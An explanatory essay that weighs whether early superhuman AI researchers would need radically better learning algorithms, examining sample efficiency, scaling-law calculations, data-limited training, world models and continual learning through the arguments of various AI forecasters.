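# Do the first superhuman AI researchers require radically better learning algorithms?

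## What is the claim, and what would count as a superhuman AI researcher?

A superhuman AI researcher is a hypothetical AI system that can do the whole job of the best human AI researchers at least as well as they do, and is faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. People who forecast AI progress watch for this milestone because a company that reached it could use those copies as a very large research staff to develop its next system. No company had reached it by December 2026.

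Forecasters disagree about what it would take to build a superhuman AI researcher. Some argue that today's training methods cannot produce one, however much computing power a company uses. These models need far more data than a person does to learn a new skill, and they keep almost nothing from their own working experience. On this view, someone would first have to invent a much better way for machines to learn, and inventions of that size are rare. Others think that today's methods, or modest improvements on them, will be enough.

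### How companies train a model today

A large language model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an update rule called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct words more likely.

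Post-training follows pretraining, which supplies most of a model's knowledge. The company trains the model further on demonstrations by human experts and on people's ratings of its answers. It then applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is trial and error on tasks whose results a program can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that passed. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview by the AI news site Transformer, credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

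After training, a model's weights stop changing, so a model that works on a project for a month ends with the weights it started with. But people get better at a job by doing it. Researchers call this ability continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without losing earlier abilities.

A deployed model can still learn from information in its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given the manual for an unfamiliar programming language may write working programs in that language minutes later. In-context learning matters here because it needs so few examples. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, rates in-context learning as already much more sample-efficient than training,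 meaning that the model learns more from each example. The essay also says that in-context learning still has "some pretty big weaknesses".

### The learning algorithm and the model it produces

The claim is about learning algorithms, not the trained models they produce. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data and experience into abilities. It includes the network's architecture, the training objective and the rule for updating the weights.

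AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trains it. It learned by playing against itself, without any examples of human play, and beat specialised programs at several board games. A network that AlphaZero has trained on chess is of little use at Go, but the same algorithm can train another network that masters Go. Forethought concludes that, in general, trained networks transfer badly between fields while learning algorithms transfer very well. The transformer, an architecture that Google researchers devised for text, also turned out to work for images, sound and robot control.

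A model might do badly at research for two reasons. Its developer may not have trained it on the right tasks, in which case the developer can build those tasks and train again with the same algorithm. Or the algorithm may need so many examples of each skill that data runs short every time the work changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, raise the second possibility, suggesting that data efficiency may be a property of the architecture and the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than of the model or its training tasks. Both work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

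In-context learning blurs this division. During training, a model acquires the skill of learning from its input, so a company might improve that skill a lot by training more with the same algorithm. A forecaster can therefore think that today's training uses data very inefficiently and still expect the resulting models to learn well enough on the job.

### What the milestone requires

The term "superhuman AI researcher" comes from the AI Futures Project. In their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland defined it as a system that does AI research as well as the field's best human, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. Specifically, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers using 5% of its computing budget, and each copy must finish tasks 30 times as fast as its best researcher. A company with 200 researchers would thus have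 6,000 copies, each doing in a day what its best researcher does in a month. The copies must also cover the specialities of the other top researchers.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project relaxed this definition. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) drops the thirtyfold requirements. The system must fully automate AI research and development and make human researchers obsolete, but it need only match the output of a project whose researchers are all as good as its best one. The new definition also separates coding from research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

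An earlier milestone, for coding, is the "automated coder", which the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dispute about learning algorithms is mostly about the gap between that coder and the superhuman AI researcher. One critic in the discussion thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* complained that "superhuman AI researcher" is a bad name because it suggests a narrow specialist, when the definition covers every activity involved in producing better models. The complaint is fair, and the sceptics' case rests on this breadth, because the wider the job is, the harder it is to train an AI for every part of it in advance.

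Forethought prefers a looser milestone, AI-human parity. A company reaches parity when it would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers, if those researchers had no AI developed after 2020. Because parity compares total progress, many fast copies of an AI could reach it even if each copy were worse than a good human at some parts of the work.

The blog Planned Obsolescence warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Its own test for full automation is whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. Parity is a different test, met when the AIs alone match the humans alone. Forethought guesses that at parity, humans and AIs working together might achieve ten times what the humans would alone. If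 so, firing the humans would cut progress by 90%, and a company at parity could still be far from passing the Planned Obsolescence test.

The claim also covers only the early generation, meaning the first models to reach the superhuman level, which people will mostly have built. It leaves out later models that AIs mainly build. Those might run on learning algorithms that no human devised, and a sceptic about the early generation can accept that these later models will learn better than people do.

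### How large an improvement is "radical"?

AI companies change their learning algorithms all the time, so the claim needs a threshold for "radically better." Here a radical improvement means a change at least as large as the transformer or RLVR, and anything smaller is a refinement. The examples below follow a ranking that Forethought uses to discuss what AIs might invent.

| Size | Example | What it changes |
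|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Mixture of experts | The network has many sections, and each word passes through only a few of them, which saves computation |
| Refinement | Sparse attention | The model compares each word with a selection of the earlier text instead of all of it |
| Radical | The transformer (2017) | Each word can draw directly on any earlier word, and training can process long texts in parallel |
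| Radical | RLVR (prominent since 2024) | Models learn from their own checked attempts as well as from human text |
| New paradigm | A replacement for both | The system might, for example, learn from its own experience from the start, with no human text |

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If several years of refinements could produce the same gain as one radical improvement, the sceptics' case would be much weaker.

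### The argument in four premises

The case against an early superhuman researcher runs as follows.

1. Today's methods, even scaled up, leave models far worse than people at learning from little data and from experience.
2. A superhuman AI researcher needs those abilities, and no other strength compensates for their absence.
3. Only a radical improvement in learning algorithms would supply them.
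4. Such an improvement is unlikely within a few years.

The conclusion that no superhuman AI researcher will arrive within a few years depends on all four premises. Refuting one would defeat this argument but would not show that such a researcher will arrive soon, because other things could delay it.

Premise 1 has the widest support. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Even Forethought, which expects very fast progress, lists sample efficiency among the weaknesses likely to persist. But the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the gap is not what it seems, and one reader added that even abstract tests of sample efficiency favour assumptions that humans already have.

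The sharpest disagreement is over premise 2. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, names continual learning and data efficiency as two especially plausible limits of current AI, but doubts that either must be overcome before AI research speeds up dramatically. A company could pool the experience of all the deployed copies of its AI, which might make up for inefficient learning. Large files of notes, regular updates to the weights and quickly built practice tasks might stand in for continual learning. Erdil (2025), then at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that more computing power, in training and in use, can compensate for a worse algorithm. Erdil expected the first human-level systems to work that way.

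The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved from one side of this premise towards the other. In mid-2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* left open whether AIs without human-level sample efficiency could solve the remaining research problems. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AIs to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, possibly within months. But he has not given up premise 1. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still maintained that models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result.

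Whether premise 2 is true can depend on the milestone. Forethought expects AIs to reach parity while they still learn less efficiently than people, because they will be much faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable. If that is right, premise 2 is false for parity, though it could still be true for a system that must do every part of the best researcher's job.

In support of premise 3, the Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that bigger models cannot close the gap and that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from a very different, brain-like kind of AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. But Byrnes and LeCun are discussing more ambitious targets than an AI researcher, so their support is indirect. Against the premise, Forethought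 points to better in-context learning and to training data that AIs write themselves, either of which might improve through refinement. But Forethought also thinks in-context learning would need models to reason in internal "thoughts" instead of words, which might itself be a radical change.

Premise 4 is uncertain. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that an advance as big as the transformer will come within three years. That is too high to ignore, but it leaves the premise more likely true than false over that period. In 2025, Erdil put the chance of finding algorithms to match the brain's by 2030 at roughly 10 to 20%. Some of the firmest believers in premise 3 are betting against premise 4. According to the news site Transformer, LeCun's start-up and that of David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, have each raised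 over a billion dollars to develop alternatives to today's language models.

Another reply to premise 4 is that AIs will find the missing algorithm themselves and set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. If superhuman researchers need the new algorithm, they can't be the ones to discover it, so this reply works only if weaker AIs, such as automated coders or systems at parity, can speed up the search enough.

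Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast contains a rough probability for something close to the first three premises. They estimated that if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, there would be a 30% chance that a scientific problem, such as data-inefficient learning, separated it from a superhuman researcher. They guessed that people working without AI help or larger training runs would need about five years to solve that problem, with an 80% range of two to 15 years. They gave a 15% chance that there would be essentially no gap, and a 55% chance that the gap would be a lack of suitable training tasks, which engineers could build.

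### Chips, and whether automation ever comes

A forecaster can accept all four premises and still expect chips to be plentiful. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of AI's effective computing power into better hardware (about 1.5 times a year), more spending on it (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (at least three times). A chip shortage would affect the hardware side. The four premises concern only how many examples an algorithm needs, which is separate from how much computation it needs, because a method can reach the same score with less computation and still need just as many examples. Forethought considers it unclear how much, if at all, the sample efficiency of training has improved. A chip shortage could also slow progress on algorithms, because the benefits of some new ones appear only in large training runs. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly block a software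 intelligence explosion, but counts it as a shortage of computing power, not of data.

The argument is compatible with AI eventually automating research. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

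## Do current AI systems learn too little from each example?

The sceptics' first premise is that today's models learn far less from each example than people do. Their third is that only a radically better learning algorithm would change this. Much of the evidence for both comes from comparing the language a person takes in while growing up with the text used to train a model.

In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Companies train their best models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. Patel sees a similar gap in physical skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of physical experience, Waymo and Tesla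 have needed at least a thousand times more data for their self-driving cars.

In a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard compared how much play an AI system and a person need to master the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league by imitating recorded human games and then playing against itself for, by Bouchard's figure, 60,000 years of game time. For the person, Bouchard deliberately exaggerated, assuming a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. That is about 23 years of play, so AlphaStar would still have needed more than 2,500 times as much. The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the self-play at about 13,300 years, which lowers the ratio to under 600.

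Bouchard concludes that scaling cannot make up for such slow learning. Large datasets don't exist for many skills. There are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, for example. And if a job keeps changing, a system that needs thousands of times more practice than a person will always be out of date. Bouchard counts AI research among the jobs that change most, and puts the chance of artificial general intelligence before the end of 2032 at less than one in 1,000.

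The AlphaStar comparison doesn't justify that much confidence. AlphaStar began as an untrained network, whereas a person new to StarCraft already knows what maps, soldiers and ambushes are. According to the LessWrong post, most of the famous ratios have this flaw.

### What people bring to a new task

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much players rely on what they already know. They redrew a simple game of platforms, ladders and spikes to remove familiar cues. In some versions every object was a plain block. In others, a busy background hid the ladders, or the whole picture was turned on its side. People finished the original game in about two minutes, but needed more than 20 when the researchers masked the main cues about objects together. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising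 moves. A reinforcement learning agent on a similar game hardly slowed down when most of these cues were removed, because it had never used them.

Prior knowledge probably helps more than this tenfold slowdown suggests, because even the hardest version left players with their sense of space and their expectation that objects persist. But people acquire much of that knowledge during their own lives, from the same 200 million words and from their senses. The experiment therefore helps explain why adults learn new games quickly, but not how children learn so much in the first place from so little data.

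Some people answer that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Evolution therefore cannot have stored anything like a trained network, but it could have supplied a good design, including the brain's structure, its learning rule and innate drives like curiosity. The appeal to evolution does not help the critics of premise 3 much, because the sceptics think a better design for learning is what AI lacks.

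Sensory data is another candidate. An appendix to the LessWrong post estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes of data by the age of 12, around 15 times as much as a frontier model's training text. Patel's estimate for all the senses up to adulthood is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens.

The two estimates differ mainly because most of what the eyes send is repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, gives the example of someone sitting in a room staring at a screen. Attempts to measure the real content of an image usually give a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel, Gwern and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes all add that people who cannot see or hear are still generally intelligent, although they receive far less of this data. Byrnes also points out that a fair count should include the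 images and video in the models' training data. Sensory data is the weakest of the explanations for the gap.

### Would a much larger model need much less data?

Larger models learn more from each token. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or synapses, while Patel estimates that frontier models have about five trillion parameters, or weights. So perhaps AI companies only need to build bigger networks.

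Patel's answer relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, after training more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model in the same paper:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from their training runs.

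The computing power for a training run is roughly proportional to N times D, so on a fixed budget a company that doubles the model must halve the data. The best split is the one where a 1% increase in size would reduce the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. Those two reductions are proportional to α·A/N^α and β·B/D^β. Setting them equal gives

A/N^α = (β/α) · B/D^β

At this "compute-optimal" point, the size and data terms together add up to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term vanishes, so the data term alone can be that big without any change in the loss. The amount of data needed falls from D to

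D · (1 + β/α)^(−1/β)

In the original fit, α was 0.3392 and β was 0.2849, and the infinitely large model needs 8.5 times less data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the software behind that fit had stopped too early. The corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, reduce the saving to 7.1 times. Patel rounds the saving to about ten times and compares it with a gap of thousands to millions. On the crude assumption that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a model as big as the brain would be 20 times the size of today's and would need only about four times less data.

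*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) found that when data is scarce, larger models gain more from extra data. The 2022 Chinchilla law misses this because it adds separate terms for model size and data, which implies that extra data helps small and large models equally. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) raised the sum of the two terms to a power, so that each term's effect depends on the other. This version was usually more accurate than the original, especially for models with very much or very little data for their size.

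Patel's conclusion still holds under the new law. Two models have the same loss whenever their sums are the same, and the best split of a budget follows the same rule as before, so the formula for the saving keeps its form and only the exponents change. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted another set of exponents to new experiments.

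| Exponents from | Form of the law | Data saving with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Terms added | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Terms added, corrected fit | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | Terms added, new experiments | 8.5 times |
| Videau and colleagues | Terms added, four fits | 4.3 to 14 times |
| Videau and colleagues | Terms coupled, four fits | 2.6 to 8.6 times |

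All of these numbers are extrapolated to infinitely large models from models of at most 25 billion parameters. But the fits come from different teams and datasets, and none implies a saving close to a thousandfold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also upheld the original Chinchilla advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data.

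The calculation assumes that the company starts from the compute-optimal point, which for the corrected law is about 20 tokens per parameter. Patel's figures for frontier models are close to that ratio if the models train on around 100 trillion tokens. But many companies train small models on far more data, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. If the company starts from that ratio, the corrected law implies that an infinitely large model would need about 160 times less data.

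This weakens the comparison with driving. According to the LessWrong post, the computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses. Tesla therefore needs some of its driving data to make up for a small computer, and that part of the data isn't evidence about the learning algorithm.

A deeper problem with applying the law to people is that it compares models with the same loss, and people are bad at predicting the next token. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to beat people at it, although people were far better at almost everything else. People have never reached a frontier model's loss, so they are not evidence that it can be reached with less data. A small fall in loss might also bring a large gain in some other ability, such as in-context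 learning. The calculation is good evidence that bigger models alone will not save much pretraining data, but weaker evidence for Patel's further claim that humans are on a different scaling curve.

### Training on little data with unlimited computing power

Until recently, AI companies had little reason to use data sparingly, because new text was cheaper than the computing power needed to learn more from existing text. But Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows by only 3%. Researchers have begun to study what a company could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power.

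Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a human childhood. With the usual settings, models that were too large or were trained on the text too many times began to memorise it and became worse at predicting new text. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, prevented this. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual strength. The team then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Their best ensemble, of five models, did as well as standard training on 3.75 times as much data. They estimated that this would rise to 5.17 times with unlimited models of unlimited size.

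Other projects have found larger and smaller gains. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a Q Labs project, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion. Xu and colleagues hid random words in the training text while training the model to predict the next word. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data.

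*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating the same text does harm beyond some point, and that a company should then use the computing power to train a larger model instead. By Qin and colleagues' formula, for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, endless repetition helps at most as much as about four more datasets of the same size. For a model with seven billion parameters, the limit is about one and a half. Paraphrasing the text helped small models more than repetition did, but its benefit shrank even faster as model size increased.

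A company can also have a model write new text. In one method the LessWrong post describes, a model learns from pairs of related documents to turn one into the other, then writes more documents on the same ideas. Training on these documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. The method took extra computing power to train the model that wrote the documents and to generate them.

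Kim and colleagues' fivefold gain already includes the use of larger models, so multiplying it by the eightfold gain from unlimited model size overstates the combined gain. Even so, the product is only about 40, or 80 if Q Labs' tenfold gain replaces the fivefold one, while the gap is at least 50,000-fold.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern suggests that the gap exists because companies train small models on huge amounts of text, while brains are huge and learn from little. He thinks it might work much better to train enormous models for relatively few steps on small, varied datasets, with very large updates to the weights. The experiments by Kim and colleagues test part of this idea. With strong weight decay, their models kept improving up to 140 times the size that the Chinchilla law recommends for so little data. But the improvement was levelling off, and the estimated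 limit for a single model was equivalent to having only 2.29 times as much data. They used small models and ordinary updates, so Gwern could still be right, but their results show no sign of a thousandfold gain.

### Practising inside a world model

A person can imagine what would happen after a wrong turn without taking it. Some AI systems do something similar through model-based reinforcement learning, in which a network called a world model learns to predict the results of actions and the system practises on those predictions. Current language models learn from their real attempts instead. The LessWrong post attributes much of the algorithmic part of the gap to this difference.

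*EfficientZero V2* (2024) combines a learned world model with a search through possible moves. It learned each of 26 Atari games from only 100,000 interactions, or about two hours of play. On a scale where the human score is 1, its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29, and it beat the human score on 15 games. Most of its large wins came in fast games with frequent rewards, and it did badly where rewards were rare. In one such game, Private Eye, it scored 100 points and the human about 70,000.

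Minecraft is a harder test, because players must complete a long series of tasks before they can mine a diamond. In 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* introduced the third version of a system called Dreamer, the first to learn to find diamonds without human data or a special curriculum. It took up to 100 million game steps, while an experienced player needs about 20 minutes.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that found diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned a simulation of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised inside that simulation. It clearly outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent while using 100 times less data. It needed records of the players' key presses for only 100 of those hours to learn most of how actions change the game. The researchers trained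 its two-billion-parameter models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips, so they saved data partly by using a lot of computing power.

Byrnes objects to counting only real experience. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. If it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important. A person who plays chess in their head could have spent that time learning something else, so imagined practice is part of a human lifetime too. This is a good objection to citing these systems as evidence that AI learns as efficiently as people. But an AI company mostly cares whether it can replace scarce data with computing power, and Byrnes accepts that imagined practice helps with that.

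Byrnes's own argument is about driving. He agrees that comparing a teenager's lessons with Waymo's entire dataset is unfair, since the teenager has years of other experience. So he proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he thinks somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

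The LessWrong author replied that such a system might be too big for a car. He thought there was about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 would learn to drive as well as a human from around two years of varied real driving. It would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. But two years is much more than 30 hours, and he agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for world models whose knowledge carries over to new situations. By the end, the two mainly disagreed about how unfamiliar the missing ideas will be.

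### How much data does one more skill take?

Patel's best argument compares how models and educated adults learn new skills, so it does not depend on childhood or evolution. If pretraining only brings a model to the point where an educated adult starts, the model should then pick up further skills as easily as the adult does. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that it does not. An educated person does not need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking guides. Some of the jobs are as narrow as turning old files into polished Word documents. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would try a textbook problem once or twice.

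This is evidence of what companies buy, which may be much more than a model needs. A company that sells one model to millions of customers can afford to overtrain it on every skill because, as Patel himself points out, it pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

In one of the few measurements available, Kim and colleagues took a finished model with three billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on four billion tokens scored slightly higher on mathematics tests than a single model trained on 73 billion in the usual way. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain came from better settings, since smaller batches and repeated text had raised one copy's average score from 31% to 36% before ensembling. So Patel's evidence probably exaggerates how much data a new skill requires.

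Four billion tokens is still 20 times as much language as a person encounters while growing up. Training on them raised the model's average score from 24% to 41% on tests that included grade-school word problems. No student reads that much to learn school mathematics. The model was small by 2026 standards, and a larger one would have started with more knowledge, but Patel's point holds even after the reduction in data.

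In-context learning is the main exception, since it can work from a single example. Gwern cites it, along with networks that learn from about as much text as a child encounters, as evidence that neural networks learn about as well as people in comparable tests with little data. The same model can thus learn quickly from its input but slowly through changes to its weights. How far in-context learning can replace weight updates over a long project is a question about continual learning.

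### How much of the gap comes from the learning algorithm?

A model trained on 100 trillion tokens has seen about 500,000 times as much language as Patel's young adult. Dividing by 40 to account for larger models and better training leaves a ratio of roughly 12,500. If a person's sensory experience counts as another 100 billion tokens, near the top of Patel's range, the ratio is about 1,000 before that adjustment and 25 after it. The evidence from blind and deaf people suggests the true figure is closer to 12,500 than to 25. Since people and models are good at different things, no single ratio can measure how much better one learns than the other.

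Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Models seem to need far more data than people to build a skill into their weights, but the million-fold figure is a poor measure of how much worse their learning algorithm is, because some of the difference comes from prior knowledge, small models, and companies having had no reason to save data.

Premise 3 is harder to judge. The sceptics are right that larger models will not close the gap by themselves. The LessWrong author thinks the remaining pieces are mostly familiar: world models, better rewards, replay of old experience, synthetic data and continual learning. But nobody has shown a world model broad enough to train a general language model inside it. Achieving this would probably change training at least as much as RLVR did, so it would be a radical improvement even if every ingredient already exists. His case is therefore stronger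 against the idea that AI needs something wholly unfamiliar than against premise 3.

Gwern doubts that the brain's advantage comes from a better learning algorithm, and suggests that it comes from the brain's size and the way it trains. Researchers have proposed many learning rules modelled on the brain, but none works better than backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who wondered whether GPT-4 has "a much better learning algorithm than us". Gwern may be right, but the small gains from larger models in data-limited experiments are evidence against his view.

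People who agree that something fundamental is missing disagree about how long a fix will take and how much computing power it will need. Bouchard expects a long wait because nobody knows how to fix the problem. Byrnes thinks the right algorithm could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card, although he bases that mostly on estimates of how much computation the brain does. The LessWrong post predicts that learning more from each example will take more computing power per example, because most known methods do. If so, better data efficiency will come first to the companies with the most chips, which are also the ones trying to build an AI researcher.

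## Can an AI lead research without learning on the job as people do?

The sceptics' second premise is that no other strength can make up for an AI researcher's weak learning. Patel developed the best-known argument for this from his attempts to use language models on his podcast.

By June 2025 Patel had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools that rewrote transcripts, picked out clips and helped draft essays. He rated them five out of ten. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued that their main problem was that they did not improve with use. A human editor notices small mistakes, learns what the audience likes and is far better after six months, but a user who wants to teach a model can only rewrite its instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student longer written instructions.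 He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

In 2025, AI companies were paying for training environments in which models practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job. If they won't, he argued, general AI is not close, because every job includes many small tasks that differ between workplaces and from day to day. He gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a company could easily train a model for that. Patel answered that building a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides, and then another for its next small task, would never be worthwhile.

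The dilemma is weaker for AI research than for work in general. An AI company that automates its own research has only one workplace to train for, and Patel himself remarks that top AI researchers are worth billions of dollars to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Such a company could easily justify paying for training that no biology laboratory would pay for. The dilemma also omits a middle case, in which models start with many trained skills and learn moderately well on the job. Patel expects this kind of gradual progress. He predicted that companies would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

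### Why deployed models stop learning

A company could let a model's weights keep changing while it works. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task badly damages its performance on old ones. Researchers noticed this in the early days of neural networks, according to the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*

This happens because a network stores all its skills in the same weights. Let ∇L_new be the list of how much the loss on the new task would rise if each weight increased slightly. A training step subtracts a small multiple of this list, η∇L_new, from the weights. The loss on an old task then changes by about

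−η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the tasks mostly need the same changes, the sum is positive and performance on the old task improves too. If the changes conflict, performance on the old task gets worse, and further training doesn't correct this because the old examples are no longer in the training data. A smaller η reduces the damage, but the model also learns less. According to the forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning*, updating a working model today usually results in either catastrophic forgetting or very small changes.

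Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. *The Plasticity Crisis in Continual Deep Learning* credits a 2024 paper in *Nature* with establishing that deep networks get worse at learning new tasks the longer they train on one task after another.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent can only approximate it and must keep correcting the approximation. They consider synthetic data a mistake because no simulator is as rich as the world.

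Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He relies on the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that resets a few little-used units at a time so that part of the network stays ready to learn. *The Oak Architecture*, the design he presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, also gives every weight its own learning speed, which the system adjusts itself. Weights that hold settled knowledge could then change very little while others adapt quickly.

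AI research fits the big world hypothesis well, since each new model changes which training methods work best. But the hypothesis implies only that a research system must keep its knowledge up to date, not that it must do so by updating its weights or from minute to minute. Continual-learning methods are also unproven for large models. In 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described existing continual-learning systems as toy models, far smaller than a commercial product. Continual backpropagation mainly addresses the loss of plasticity, which is a different problem from forgetting.

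### Long contexts

The simplest substitute for changing the weights is to keep everything the model has seen in its context, the input it works from. This preserves exact words, numbers and reasons. Patel found that it works within a session. After he rewrote the first few paragraphs of a draft, the model began making good suggestions for the next ones. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned from his edits. Contexts also have a maximum length, which a long project can exceed.

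Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much models gain from experience, mostly in this form. In one task, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, and scores more the fewer queries it needs. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong. Five other tasks cover work such as fixing software and forecasting sales. The team ran each system with its accumulated experience, and again with a reset before every problem, and calculated

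gain = (score with experience − score with resets) / (maximum score − score with resets)

A gain of 100% would mean experience had raised a system's score from its fresh-start level to perfect. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record in its context, gained 25.4%.

Many failures came from handling new evidence badly. In a talk that Snorkel AI published as *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa described a model that forecast furniture sales too high, then too low when it corrected itself. It then returned to its first forecast instead of trying a number in between. Another model dismissed unfamiliar data as belonging to a different study, although there was no other study.

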